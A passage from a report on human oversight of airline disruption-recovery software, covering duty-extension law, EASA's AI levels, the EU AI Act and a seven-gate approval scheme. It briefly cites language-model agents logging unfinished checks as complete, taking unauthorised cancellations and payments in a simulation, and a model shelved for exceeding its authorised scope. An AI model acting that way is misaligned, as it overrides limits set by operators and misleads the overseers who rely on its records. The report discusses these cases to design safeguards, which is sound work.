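|---|---|---|
| 20:20 | A 20-minute extension | None |
| 20:45 | A 45-minute extension, which uses up the one long extension | Within 10 days |
| 22:10 | Nothing, because the extension would exceed two hours | The crew cannot take the flight |

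If the problem arises after takeoff, the extension may be as long as the crew needs to land safely at the destination or an alternate airport, even if this takes them over the cumulative limits.

Some airlines wanted to make short extensions automatic. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a large North American pilots' union, wrote to the FAA in 2014 about a policy that treated every extension of less than 30 minutes as approved in advance. The FAA rejected the practice in *FDP Extensions and Cumulative Limits* (2015), reasoning that automatic agreement would let airlines build the extra time into their schedules. The captain and the airline must agree on every extension once they know they need it. For a short extension, the form on which the captain certifies fitness for duty can record that agreement but cannot replace it.

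This ruling predates modern recovery software but applies closely to it. A solver that treats 20:30 as the crew's limit is scheduling the extension. It should use 20:00 as the hard constraint and show a plan that needs 20 more minutes as an option that two people must agree to.

The captain may refuse an extension. In 2014, a pilot, Manuel Garciglia, asked the FAA whether a captain had to agree to one. The FAA replied that an extension is almost always optional, because the flight can be cancelled instead. It added that a trivial event, such as a five-minute air traffic delay, does not justify a two-hour extension.

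The rule does not specify who agrees on the airline's behalf. The captain is a particular person, but the "certificate holder" is a company, which could in theory let a program consent for it. This interpretation is risky because the FAA has objected to automatic approval, and the letters do not address the question directly.

A new delay can require a second agreement. ALPA, the pilots' union, described a captain who had accepted 45 extra minutes and then, still on the ground, received a request for another 45. The union thought that accepting would break the rule against a second long extension. The FAA disagreed in its *Request for Legal Interpretation of 14 CFR § 117.19(a)(1) and (2)* (2017) because the crew had not yet used the first extension. The captain and the airline may agree to several extensions before takeoff as long as the total stays within two hours. Software that tracks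 these limits must therefore distinguish the time a captain has agreed to work from the time she has worked.

The FAA also looks at what the airline could have done to avoid the extension. Its notice to inspectors, *Title 14 CFR Part 117 Flight Duty Period and Flight Time Limitation* (2026), gives the extreme example of an airline that failed to foresee a storm because it never checked the forecast. That failure was within the airline's control. Inspectors may also question a decision to extend a crew when the airline could have changed personnel. If the circumstances were within its control, the airline must take corrective action within 30 days.

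An airline's software logs could be important evidence in such a review. If a solver offered a plan with a reserve crew at 15:00 and the controller chose the extension because it was €4,000 cheaper, the airline will find it hard to argue that it had no alternative.

### Returning an aircraft to service

The FAA requires an authorised, certificated mechanic or repairman to sign the airworthiness release or log entry after maintenance on an airliner. The signature certifies, among other things, that no known condition would make the aircraft unairworthy. A repairman may sign only for the kind of work he is employed and certificated to do. Under *14 C.F.R. § 121.709*, an airline may state in its manual that the signature itself stands for all the required certifications, so the mechanic need not write them out each time. Different rules apply to repair stations abroad.

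European maintenance organisations work in a similar way: authorised certifying staff issue a certificate of release to service once they have verified the work.

These rules offer protection when a language-model agent records an unfinished check as complete, as in the previous chapter's example of the misread maintenance message. The agent's entry has no legal force. If the airline lets the solver treat an aircraft as available only when the signed release is in the maintenance system, the mistake cannot put the aircraft back into the plan. If the solver reads the agent's summary instead, somebody may notice the missing signature only when the crew arrives at the aircraft.

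### Europe relies more on the captain

Rule ORO.GEN.110 of the EU's air operations regulation requires an airline to establish and maintain a system for exercising operational control over every flight, and to describe the responsibilities in its operations manual. The rule does not require a certificated dispatcher to share legal responsibility for each flight with the captain. A European airline therefore has more freedom than one bound by such a requirement to decide which ground tasks belong to staff and which to software, but it also has one fewer person with legally protected authority to refuse.

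ORO.FTL.205 allows the commander, the captain in charge of the flight, to extend the flight duty period by up to two hours, or three if the airline has assigned extra pilots so that the crew can rest in flight. The extension must respond to unforeseen circumstances that begin at or after the time the crew reports for duty, so a solver cannot use the extension when it plans the next day's schedule overnight.

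Before deciding, the commander must ask all crew members how alert they are. If unforeseen circumstances could lead to severe fatigue, she must shorten the duty period or lengthen the rest that follows. She reports each extension to the airline. If the extension exceeded one hour, the airline must send a copy of the report to the authority within 28 days. The airline must also have a non-punitive process for using this discretion.

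In the United States, the captain and the airline must both agree to extend a duty period, while in Europe the commander decides. In both systems a controller can ask for an extension but cannot count on one. Duty limits vary between countries and can change, as India's new duty-time rules show.

### Decisions the airline can make for itself

The rules leave most of a recovery plan to the airline. No US or EU rule described above requires a named person to approve a cancellation made for commercial reasons, the choice of one airworthy aircraft over another, or a passenger's new seat. An airline can give these decisions to a duty manager, a junior controller or a program. It must still provide any compensation and care the law requires, and comply with limits such as the US rules on tarmac delays.

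Many commercial decisions still lead to one that the law reserves for a named person. The table breaks down a typical US plan, and its last column is an interpretation of the rules.

| Part of the plan | Who may choose it | Whose agreement the flight still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a half-empty flight | The airline | Nobody's |
| Cancel a flight because it is unsafe | The dispatcher, who must also act on the captain's opinion | Nobody's |
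| Delay a flight | The airline | Captain and dispatcher, who must be satisfied that it is still legal and safe |
| Swap aircraft | The airline | Captain and dispatcher; a mechanic if the new aircraft is coming out of maintenance |
| Extend a crew's duty | Captain and airline together | Captain and dispatcher, for the flight itself |
| Rebook passengers | The airline | Nobody's |

An aircraft swap shows why approving a whole plan cannot replace these smaller approvals. A US dispatch release includes the aircraft's identification number, so a swap made after the release creates more work for the dispatcher and the captain. Suppose a solver's plan changes the aircraft on 24 flights that dispatchers have already released, and reviewing each flight again takes 10 to 12 minutes. After the duty manager approves the plan, the dispatchers still need four to five hours of work in total. Unless several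 of them are free, the plan may miss its decision window even though the solver finished in time.

### EASA's levels of AI

The rules described so far apply whatever tools an airline uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also writing rules specifically for AI. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguished four levels by how the system and its human user share the work. The examples from operations control are not EASA's.

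| EASA level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a control centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct interaction with a user or a link to decisions | A program sorts last month's delay records |
| 1 | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | A solver ranks recovery plans and a controller chooses one |
| 2 | Cooperates with people and takes automatic decisions or actions under their oversight | Software rebooks passengers while a controller watches and can stop it |
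| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Software publishes overnight aircraft changes that nobody reviews |

The same solver can be at different levels depending on how the airline uses it. If a controller must approve each plan, the solver is probably at Level 1. If the airline switches to a timed veto, where the software carries out a plan unless someone stops it before a deadline, the solver moves to Level 2 without any change to its code.

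EASA also proposes that a tool may not need formal qualification if people or other systems fully and independently verify its output. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. Large recovery plans may be hard to verify independently. A SWISS controller cannot recheck 100 changed rotations by hand, and running the plan through the crew-rule program that the solver already used would not be an independent check, because the second run would repeat any error in the program. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

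EASA's proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI do not yet bind an airline's control centre. EASA published them on 10 November 2025 in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the notice covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them.

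The proposal is a general framework. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue a second proposal in 2026 to connect the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. Airlines will not know how EASA intends to treat operations control until that proposal is issued. Bailey also quotes EASA's intention to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", which might include passenger rebooking or overnight fuel savings.

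EASA's guidance has moved ahead of its rulemaking. In June 2026 EASA released a third issue of its AI concept paper for comment, and the consultation closed on 12 August. The new issue adds Level 3 systems and techniques such as symbolic AI, in which programs reason from explicit rules and facts.

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is mainly about showing that AI in aviation systems is safe. One of its principles is that the industry should treat AI as a tool and hold people responsible for it. The roadmap is not a regulation and does not change the duties of captains, dispatchers or mechanics.

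### Whether the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets out detailed requirements for human oversight, but they apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Most recovery tools probably fall outside that class.

Some operations control tools may not count as AI under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's definition of AI exclude certain systems that speed up or approximate traditional mathematical optimisation. There is at least a reasonable argument that a solver like the IrrOptimizer, which uses column generation, is outside the Act. The argument is weaker for a delay predictor trained on past flights, and there is none for a language-model agent.

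A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates. Article 2(2) exempts several transport products from most of the Act, because their own sector's rules are supposed to include equivalent requirements. In aviation, this exemption, often called the aviation carve-out, covers only certain security equipment and the design, production and sale of aircraft, specifically unmanned ones. An airline's recovery software is neither, so it is not high-risk on this ground, and the airline cannot rely on the carve-out as a general exemption.

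Article 108 deals with aviation separately. Under the version adopted in 2024, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components in airworthiness, air traffic management and unmanned aircraft. That version did not include airline operations, though the Commission later proposed adding them. EASA says NPA 2025-07 supports AI in the Article 108 fields and provides a framework that could later extend to others.

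The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. It includes safety components for road traffic and some utilities, but not air traffic. The more relevant category is employment, which covers AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics, and AI that monitors and evaluates their performance.

Two crew-recovery tools might both select the same pilot, Anna, for an evening flight. One selects her because she is qualified on the aircraft, is already in Amsterdam and can legally work five more hours. This tool probably isn't high-risk, since it uses qualifications, location and working hours. The other selects her because she has accepted nine of her last ten requests to work late, while her colleague Ben often refuses. That tool very likely is high-risk, because it allocates work according to individual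 behaviour. A tool that uses fatigue scores could fall into either category, depending on whether it calculates them from roster hours or from data about the particular pilot.

The provider of a high-risk tool must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse its recommendations, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. The airline must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

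Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision in advance. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for some biometric identification systems. A timed veto could therefore satisfy Article 14 if the controller has enough time and information to use it. US duty-time law is stricter on this point because it does not treat the captain's silence as agreement.

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. Prompt Media's *UE vrea să simplifice normele privind IA* (2026) reported the political agreement in May, under which the rules for employment and the other listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products from 2 August 2028. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. An airline buying a tool like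 the second one now would probably still be using it when the duties begin.

### What pilots, dispatchers and airlines want

ALPA's letters on duty time are about company policies and don't mention AI, but they suggest how the union would react if software extended crews' hours by default. It objected when an airline treated a captain's consent to a few extra minutes as automatic, and it wanted a stricter limit on repeated extensions than the FAA was willing to impose. ALPA and the European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots, have also campaigned against plans to leave a single pilot in the cockpit. Those campaigns concern cockpit staffing rather than who approves a recovery plan, but both groups defend a similar principle, that a second qualified person should be able to catch a mistake.

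Dispatchers' views are less clear. Alaska's management reported that its dispatchers came to accept Flyways, and Akhtar's paper gives one dispatcher's view. Neither is a formal position from a dispatchers' union.

Airlines and suppliers tend to stress that people stay in charge, as Alaska did with Flyways. Kairós Aeroespacial, whose cockpit decision tool was a finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026, told AVweb, "The pilot remains the decision-maker." The claim that people stay in charge fits the law well for Flyways, because a route that a dispatcher accepts becomes part of a release that the dispatcher and captain must both sign.

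Suppliers also have a practical reason to say their tools only advise. Such a tool belongs at EASA's Level 1, and it may need no formal qualification if someone independently verifies its output. An airline that buys one on those terms has to do the verification itself and pay for the staff.

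## Dividing a recovery decision into gates

No airline appears to have published a scheme of gates for its recovery software. Davies and colleagues describe how SWISS controllers edit and publish the solvers' plans, but they set out no approval levels. In the nearest public example, the Brazilian airline, a supervisor checked the plans and the duty manager approved drastic measures. Several suppliers have published proposals. The sequence below is another proposal, based on aviation rules, documented software and some of the suppliers' ideas.

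| Gate | Input | Check | Who or what performs it | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are the data current and consistent? | Aircraft, crew, maintenance and booking records | The records are recent and agree with each other | A program compares them; the responsible desk settles conflicts | Someone corrects the record before the solver uses it |
| 2. Is intervention needed? | A forecast of the day if nobody changes the schedule | The problem will outlast the slack or break a limit | A controller | Leave the schedule alone and set a time to look again |
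| 3. Does the plan meet every hard constraint? | The solver's plan and the rules | No limit is broken | A checking program separate from the solver | Return the plan to the solver, naming the broken rule |
| 4. How large, reversible and safety-relevant is it? | The legal plan | Flights affected, last moment to undo it, effect on safety | A program measures; a controller may ask for more scrutiny | The plan goes to a more senior approver |
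| 5. Has the right person signed? | The plan and a list of required approvers | Each has approved this exact version | The named people; a program verifies who they are | Nobody carries out the plan |
| 6. Is it still valid? | The signed plan and fresh data | The facts behind the approvals still hold | A program, just before each step | Stop that step and return to gate 1 |
| 7. Is it working? | Events compared with the plan | Everyone has the change and flights are following it | A named controller | Fix the problem or start a new decision |

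### A long-haul aircraft that cannot fly

The following disruption at a US airline is invented, and all times are local to its hub. A flight with 240 passengers is due to leave at 16:30 and takes eight and a half hours. Its crew reported for duty at 15:00 and may work until 03:00, so the flight must leave by 18:30. At 15:10 mechanics find a hydraulic leak that they cannot repair before 21:00. A second aircraft of the same type has no flight until 08:00 the next morning.

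At gate 1, a program finds that the main operational system lists the second aircraft at the terminal, while the maintenance system lists it at a hangar. Both records are only a few minutes old, so checking their age would not have revealed the problem. A controller telephones the hangar, confirms that the aircraft is there and corrects the record by 15:14. Towing the aircraft to the terminal and preparing it will take 140 minutes. If the solver had used the wrong record, it would have proposed a departure time that the ground staff couldn't meet.

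At Gate 2, the controller takes a minute to decide whether to intervene. If the airline waits for the repair, the flight will leave at least two and a half hours too late for its crew, so somebody has to act. On many days, nobody would need to. A solver can nearly always find some change that lowers the cost slightly, but Davies and colleagues note that a controller must review and implement each change to a crew's roster, and that crews generally prefer to keep the roster they have. A ten-minute delay that the next stop will absorb isn't worth a roster change.

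The solver now runs for three minutes. At 15:18 it proposes that the second aircraft take the flight at 17:45 and that the first, once repaired, take the 08:00 flight. The crew would finish at 02:15, which is 45 minutes within its limit.

### Why separate code should check the hard constraints

Gate 3 checks the duty limit even though the solver already has it in its model, because someone may have coded the rule wrongly or the solver may have a bug. TCS, an IT services company that advises airlines, proposes building safety rules and legal obligations into the software that generates the options, so that every option is compliant. That is sensible, but it doesn't protect against these errors.

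A program that produces the cheapest recovery plan in some cases can produce unusable plans in others, so an airline can't judge it by cost alone. This happened in a contest for airline recovery software that ROADEF, the French operational research society, ran in 2008 and 2009. Amadeus supplied the problem, according to *Disruption Management for Commercial Airlines*. In the qualifying round, one team's program found the cheapest plan on two of the ten cases, beating the next best by about 16% and 28%. On five of the other cases, its plans were infeasible, meaning that they broke the contest's rules.

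The final round had a time limit of 600 seconds. The nine teams' programs failed in only 2 of 90 attempts on ten public cases, but in 30 of 72 attempts on eight similar secret cases. ROADEF counts both infeasible plans and missing answers as failures, so the figures don't show how many plans were illegal. The programs are also very old, and a current commercial solver would probably do much better. But the difference between the public and secret cases is a good reason to check every live plan, however well the solver did in trials.

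Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. The solver may compare thousands of combinations of aircraft, crews and times, while the checker only has to add eight and a half hours to 17:45 and confirm that the result is before 03:00. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026) makes the same point about search problems in general, where the program that verifies an answer can be far simpler than the one that found it. Simpler code is easier for a second team to write and test.

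Some solvers can help with the check. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), the optimisation solver SCIP is so complex that nobody can currently prove its code correct. Instead, it can write a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can verify. Writing and verifying the certificate together take no longer than solving the problem, so a three-minute run would take six minutes at most.

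*Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) cites cases where solvers returned incorrect results and describes a minimum check, which is to confirm that the solution is feasible and that its cost matches the figure the solver reported. This check is usually enough for recovery on the day of operations, because controllers need a legal plan at a known cost and can do without proof that no cheaper plan exists.

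The checker must be independent of the solver, so SWISS could not reuse the crew-rule program that its solver already runs. It would be better to have people write the checker from the original rule book, and to have it read crew hours directly from the crew system instead of from the solver's copy.

Even this can't catch everything. *RPX* (2026), which presents a way to certify that two versions of an optimisation model match, points out that someone must separately check whether the model correctly translates the written rules. Suppose a labour agreement counts a crew's rest from arrival at the hotel, but both teams of programmers count it from when the aircraft parks. The solver and the checker will both accept a roster that breaks the agreement. An airline could look for such errors by running both programs on old rosters that crew specialists have already marked as legal or illegal.

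Checkers also have bugs. The log in ROADEF's *Challenge 2009 solution checker* (2008) lists about a dozen corrections in under six months. One removed a false warning that an aircraft had left before the end of its maintenance. When the solver's and checker's results differ, the checker may therefore be wrong, but the airline should treat the plan as illegal until a person has found the cause.

In the example, the separate program reads the crew's reporting time, the flight time and the second aircraft's maintenance record, and passes the plan at 15:19.

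### How much scrutiny, and whose signature

Gate 4 determines how much more attention the plan needs. TCS warns that reversing a cancellation or crew change already under way can make the disruption worse. StackAI's *How JetBlue can transform airline operations and passenger experience with agentic AI*, a supplier's proposal rather than an account of JetBlue's practice, suggests asking whether a person can easily undo an action and how much damage a mistake would do.

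Size, reversibility and safety should be assessed separately, because a plan can score well on one and badly on another. Rebooking 300 passengers is a large change but has little effect on flight safety. Sending an aircraft over an ocean with a faulty system affects only one flight but could be dangerous. If the airline averaged the three into one score, a plan's small size and reversibility might offset a serious safety problem. A high-risk result on any one of them should be enough to send the plan to a more senior approver.

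The plan in the example changes two flights and delays 240 people by 75 minutes. Staff can undo it fairly easily until they start fuelling. It is relevant to safety because it puts a different aircraft on an ocean crossing and leaves the crew less spare time. At this airline, the supervisor on the aircraft desk must approve such a swap. Larger plans would go to the duty manager, with cut-off values taken from the airline's risk thresholds.

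The supervisor approves the swap at 15:25. The dispatcher then spends 12 minutes reviewing the flight with its new aircraft, and the captain signs the release at 15:45. The supervisor's approval allows the airline to reassign the aircraft, but the aircraft can't take off until the dispatcher and the captain have both signed.

Every signature at gate 5 should apply to only one numbered version of the plan. If the solver later finds a version that is €2,000 cheaper but leaves at 18:05, the supervisor has not approved it, even if it looks almost the same on screen. The software must ask for her approval again and should show her what has changed.

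### Why validity is checked again at execution

A plan that is sound when someone signs it can be illegal an hour later. US dispatching rules already set time limits on several approvals. Under eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, a domestic flight needs new authorisation to continue from an intermediate stop named in its release if it stays there for more than an hour. For an international flight, the limit is six hours.

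De-icing sets a shorter time limit. The fluid protects an aircraft for an estimated "holdover time", which starts when staff begin the final application. If that time runs out before takeoff, the crew may not rely on the earlier treatment alone. Staff can treat the aircraft again, use another procedure the regulator has approved, or check within the five minutes before takeoff begins that the wings and other critical surfaces are clear.

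Other approvals depend on conditions rather than a set time. On a long ocean crossing, the release lists airports where the aircraft could land in an emergency. Before the aircraft passes a defined point on the route, the forecasts for the required airports must still be good enough, and someone must tell the crew about any changes since departure. If an airport no longer qualifies, the airline may be able to amend the release and add another.

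Gate 6 applies the same two ideas to recovery plans. The software stores each approval with an expiry time and a list of the facts behind it, such as the aircraft's location, its open faults and the expected departure time. Just before each step that is hard to undo, a program reads those facts again and repeats the check from gate 3.

The program also has to allow for changes by other desks, which in the Brazilian centre sometimes went unreported. While the supervisor is reading the plan, someone else might give the second aircraft to another flight. Before changing any records, the program should therefore check that each one's version number matches the version the supervisor saw. If any number differs, it should change nothing, because a half-completed swap could leave two flights assigned to the same aircraft.

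The swap passes at 15:25, so the airline enters it in the live schedule and towing begins. The program repeats the check at 17:00, just before boarding. Fuelling has gone well, the expected departure is 17:50, and the crew will finish at 02:20, so boarding starts.

### Why the proposing tool should not change the live schedule

Suppliers disagree about how much their software should do alone. In Tech Mahindra's *Transforming Airline Disruption Recovery with Agentic AI*, the AI chooses a plan and carries it out, updating the departure system, rebooking passengers and notifying ground staff. SITA's *Aviation's disruption cost is a problem created by the clock* argues that tools that only present options to a person are agents in name only. StackAI proposes starting with read-only access and later adding actions that need approval.

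If the tool that proposes a plan can also change the live schedule, every gate depends on that tool working correctly. A bug could cause a plan to bypass them, and so could a language-model agent that misreads "hold this until the supervisor agrees". Giving the agent a login that can't make the change is a much stronger safeguard than telling it to wait for approval.

A safer arrangement uses two programs. The planning tool can read the schedule and submit a plan. A small execution program has write access, and it accepts only plans that carry the required signatures and pass gate 6. It does no planning, so its developers can keep it simple and test it thoroughly. Passing the plan from one program to the other takes a fraction of a second, so the speed Tech Mahindra argues for does not require giving the planning tool write access.

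SWISS's published arrangement is similar in that the solvers return a plan on request and a controller decides whether to publish it. Davies and colleagues do not describe the permissions behind this, so it is unclear whether the suite could technically publish a plan by itself.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) offers some experimental evidence for putting a check outside the agent. It added a rule check in code to a simulated airline customer-service desk run by a language-model agent. The check blocked 33 actions, including 14 cancellations that the airline's policy did not allow and 8 payments of the wrong amount. The rate of wrongful actions fell by 19 percentage points.

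The agent's task success rate also rose by 15 points, with a plausible range of 4 to 26. This may be because a blocked agent can try again correctly. In one case, the agent tried to change the flights on a basic-economy ticket before upgrading it. The correct solution included the same change, but only after the upgrade.

This simulation covered passenger service, not crews or aircraft rotations, and used fairly modest models. Stronger models would probably break simple rules less often, but they can still exceed their permissions. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

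### Finding out whether the plan worked

A correct schedule change can still fail if it doesn't reach everyone who has to act on it. SITA gives the example of software that replaces a crew about to exceed its legal hours. The ground handler never sees the change and has already sent its team elsewhere. Nobody discovers the conflict until 20 minutes before departure, when it is too late to fix.

Gate 7 therefore starts with the people who have to act on the plan. At 15:35, ten minutes after the swap, the controller responsible for it checks for confirmations from the crew, the fuel company, the caterer and the baggage team. The caterer has not replied, so the controller calls and learns that its truck is waiting beside the broken aircraft. The mistake causes a delay of a few minutes, far less than if it had been discovered at 17:30.

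The flight leaves at 17:50, but the decision is still open because the first aircraft must fly at 08:00 the next morning. The controller sets a check for 22:00, an hour after the earliest time the mechanics can finish. If there is no signed maintenance release by then, the airline has ten hours to find another aircraft. A named person on the night shift must take over the check, or it will probably be forgotten at the handover.

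### The same swap, stopped before boarding

Now suppose everything is the same until 16:20, when lightning stops the fuelling. The second aircraft is at the terminal, the supervisor has approved the swap, the captain and dispatcher have signed the release, and nothing in the signed documents looks wrong.

At 17:00 the program repeats the gate 6 check. The ground staff now expect the flight to leave at 18:50, so the crew would finish at 03:20, 20 minutes over its limit. The program blocks boarding and shows the controller which limit the plan would break. The swap may still be useful, but it needs a different crew or a new agreement.

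Before takeoff, the captain and the airline could agree to a 20-minute extension. The program's plan cannot depend on that agreement, and in this case the captain says she is too tired. At 17:05 the crew desk calls a reserve crew, which needs 90 minutes to reach the airport and another hour to prepare. The revised plan goes through the gates again, and the flight leaves at 19:35.

If nobody had redone the calculation until the aircraft was ready at 18:50, the reserve crew could not have left before 21:20. Redoing it at 17:00 saved the passengers an hour and three quarters. A program that redid it whenever the expected departure changed might have saved more, because the lightning began 40 minutes earlier.

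### What the gates cost in time

One objection is that an operations control centre doesn't have time for seven gates. Davies and colleagues point out that an airline can't rebook people onto a flight that leaves in 30 minutes if the decision takes 45. In the example, 15 minutes pass between the fault report and the start of towing. The crew has only 45 minutes to spare, and badly arranged gates could easily use up that margin and make the flight illegal.

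Much of that time depends on the order of the work. The second aircraft needs 140 minutes from the start of towing to departure, so the possible arrangements compare as follows.

| When towing starts | Departure | Time left before the crew's latest departure |
|---|---|---|
| After the last signature, at 15:45 | 18:05 | 25 minutes |
| After the supervisor's approval, at 15:25 | 17:45 | 45 minutes |
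| As soon as gate 1 has located the aircraft, at 15:14 | 17:34 | 56 minutes |

The dispatcher and captain can work while the aircraft is being towed, because they only need to finish before takeoff. While the solver runs, the crew desk can ask which reserve crews are available. The automated checks at gates 3 and 6 should take seconds for a single swap. But gate 3 can't begin until there is a plan, and the last check at gate 6 has to wait until just before the step it protects.

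SayFlight's *A Diversion Decision, Two Ways* imagines a similar arrangement for a charter jet with an engine warning. Maintenance staff, customer service and the dispatcher look at the same screen and check different things at the same time. Within four minutes they compare three airports and choose one with an approved repair firm and a replacement jet. The customer arrives three hours late instead of seven. SayFlight's founder invented the event and the timings, and his company sells this kind of system, so the example illustrates parallel checking but isn't evidence of how fast it is.

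Desks can work in parallel safely only if they are all checking the same version of the plan, so when one desk changes it, the others must be alerted.

None of this applies to an emergency in flight, when the captain can act at once.

### Approving some actions in advance

The 15:14 start in the table requires someone to have authorised the tow before the disruption. Aviation already has a well-developed model for advance approval in the Minimum Equipment List. It sets out the instruments and equipment that may be out of order at takeoff. The eCFR requires the list to have official approval. The pilots must have access to it and to records of the faulty items, and the airline must follow every condition attached to them. Some equipment can never be on the list, including anything essential for safe flight in all operating conditions.

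An airline could write a similar list for recovery actions. Each entry would name the action, the conditions, the exclusions and the person who approved it. The entry for towing might cover any aircraft with no flight in the next six hours and no open maintenance work. If the swap does not go ahead, staff tow the aircraft back.

StackAI's *How Delta can transform airline operations and passenger experience with agentic AI* proposes a similar arrangement, in which software carries out low-risk actions automatically and sends the rest for approval. It does not describe Delta's actual practice. An airline that adopted the idea could still keep the proposing tool away from the live schedule, because the execution program would carry out the listed actions.

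Some aircraft swaps might also qualify. Davies and colleagues explain that the Schedule Optimizer can keep an existing crew plan valid if each flight keeps its aircraft type and flights stay on the same aircraft when the crew has no time to change between them. The solver does not alter departure times, so a swap that meets both conditions leaves the crew's hours unchanged. An airline could approve that class of swap once and skip the full crew check each time. These restrictions give the solver fewer options, so it finds smaller savings.

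The swap in the example would not qualify, because the flight leaves 75 minutes late. Automatically extending the crew's duty would not qualify either, because the FAA has rejected advance agreement even for short extensions.

Small approved actions can also add up. One tow uses one spare aircraft, but five tows on a bad afternoon might use all of them, even though none would look unusual by itself. The list therefore needs a limit on the total as well as conditions for each action.

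### The same gates weeks ahead

When an airline assigns crews to flights four weeks ahead, it has time to work through the same seven questions. Suppose the planning software gives the crew in the example too little rest after an earlier trip. A checker finds the error on Monday night, and a planner corrects it on Tuesday, before the crew sees the roster. The same error at 15:19 on the day of the flight would leave the controller only a few minutes to find another crew.

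Slow planning makes gate 1 easier too. Davies and colleagues observe that when staff solve a problem at most once every few weeks, they can ignore small conflicts in the data or fix them by hand. Controllers who solve several problems a day under time pressure need software that resolves the conflicts or a screen that lets them resolve them quickly.

Planners also have time for more thorough checks. They can let a solver run twice as long to produce and verify a certificate, or ask crew representatives to review unusual rosters. *RecovAir* presents a simulator of how a recovery decision affects the rest of an airline's network. A controller might have time to simulate one or two plans on the day, while planners could test a roster overnight against hundreds of invented storms and breakdowns, and change it if the crews ran out of hours too often.

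Gate 6 becomes more important as the interval between planning and the flight grows. In four weeks, pilots fall ill, flights change and aircraft go in for repair, so a check from the planning stage is weak evidence that the crew can legally fly on the day of the flight. The airline can save time by reusing results that still hold, such as a pilot's qualification on the aircraft type, but it has to recalculate the remaining duty hours that day.

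## Setting the risk thresholds

An airline that wants people to review its riskier recovery plans must decide how much risk justifies a review. Each review takes staff time and delays the plan, and sometimes the reviewer rejects a plan that was fine. No airline appears to have published its thresholds, but a short calculation shows what they depend on. The euro figures below are invented, except for the EU's compensation amounts.

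### When a review pays for itself

The calculation needs seven quantities:

- p, the chance that the recommendation is wrong
- L, the loss if the airline carries out a wrong recommendation
- h, the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one
- f, the chance that a reviewer rejects a good one
- G, the cost of losing a good one
- c, the cost of the reviewer's time
- D, the cost of waiting for the review

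If the airline skips the review, it loses pL on average. If it reviews the plan, it always pays c and D. It still loses L if the plan is wrong and the reviewer misses the error, and it pays G if the plan is good and the reviewer rejects it. The average cost is then

c + D + p(1 − h)L + (1 − p)fG

A review pays when this is less than pL. Rearranging gives

p > (c + D + fG) / (hL + fG)

The right-hand side is the risk threshold. Suppose a wrong plan costs €60,000 and losing a good one costs €8,000. The reviewer catches 60% of wrong plans and rejects 5% of good ones. The review takes €50 of staff time, and the wait costs €400. The threshold is

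(50 + 400 + 400) / (36,000 + 400) ≈ 2.3%

so a review is worthwhile if more than about one in 43 such plans is wrong. Changing one or two of the values moves the threshold a long way.

| Situation | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Values as above | 2.3% |
| The review runs alongside other work, so D is 0 | 1.2% |
| The reviewer catches only 20% of wrong plans | 6.9% |
| Waiting costs €4,000 | 12% |
| The reviewer catches only 20% and waiting costs €4,000 | 36% |

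A reviewer who rarely catches errors is worth consulting only about quite doubtful plans. An airline could misuse this result by giving reviewers too little time to find errors and then dropping the reviews because they find so few. The catch rate h is hard to guess, and experiments on how people judge computer advice are a better guide to it than a manager's impression.

The cost of waiting, D, comes mostly from the chance of missing the decision window. If a missed window adds €60,000 in costs and the review has a one in 15 chance of causing that, D is €4,000. If a dispatcher can review the flight while ground staff tow the aircraft, D is close to zero.

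The formula assumes that catching an error saves all of L. In practice, controllers then need another plan, which also costs money. If the replacement costs €20,000 more than a sound plan would have, catching the error saves only €40,000, and the threshold rises from 2.3% to 3.5%.

### Why hard constraints stay outside the calculation

If waiting cost €40,000, the threshold in the example would exceed 100%, so under the formula the airline would carry out the plan unreviewed even if it were certain to be wrong. That is reasonable if "wrong" means too expensive, but unacceptable if it means that a crew will exceed its legal hours, because nobody at the airline may trade that limit for money.

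Only plans that pass the legality check at gate 3 should go on to the cost calculation. That check shows whether a plan is legal, so there is no need to estimate p. Setting L at €10 million for an illegal plan isn't enough to rule it out, because a large enough disruption could still make breaking the law look worthwhile.

By contrast, Davies and colleagues treat the preference for spare minutes between flights in the Schedule Optimizer as a soft constraint, which the solver may violate for a penalty. L can include a penalty of this kind.

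Some plans are legal now but may not stay legal. Suppose a crew is expected to finish 45 minutes before its limit, and there is a 4% chance of a delay longer than that. The calculation should include that 4% chance, with L as the cost of calling a reserve crew and holding the passengers. The original crew still can't fly if the delay happens.

### Where an estimate of p could come from

The airline first has to define a wrong recommendation. It might count a recommended plan as wrong if controllers could not carry it out, or if another plan available at the time would have cost at least €10,000 less. Without a fixed definition, two controllers could classify the same plan differently, making the error rate unreliable.

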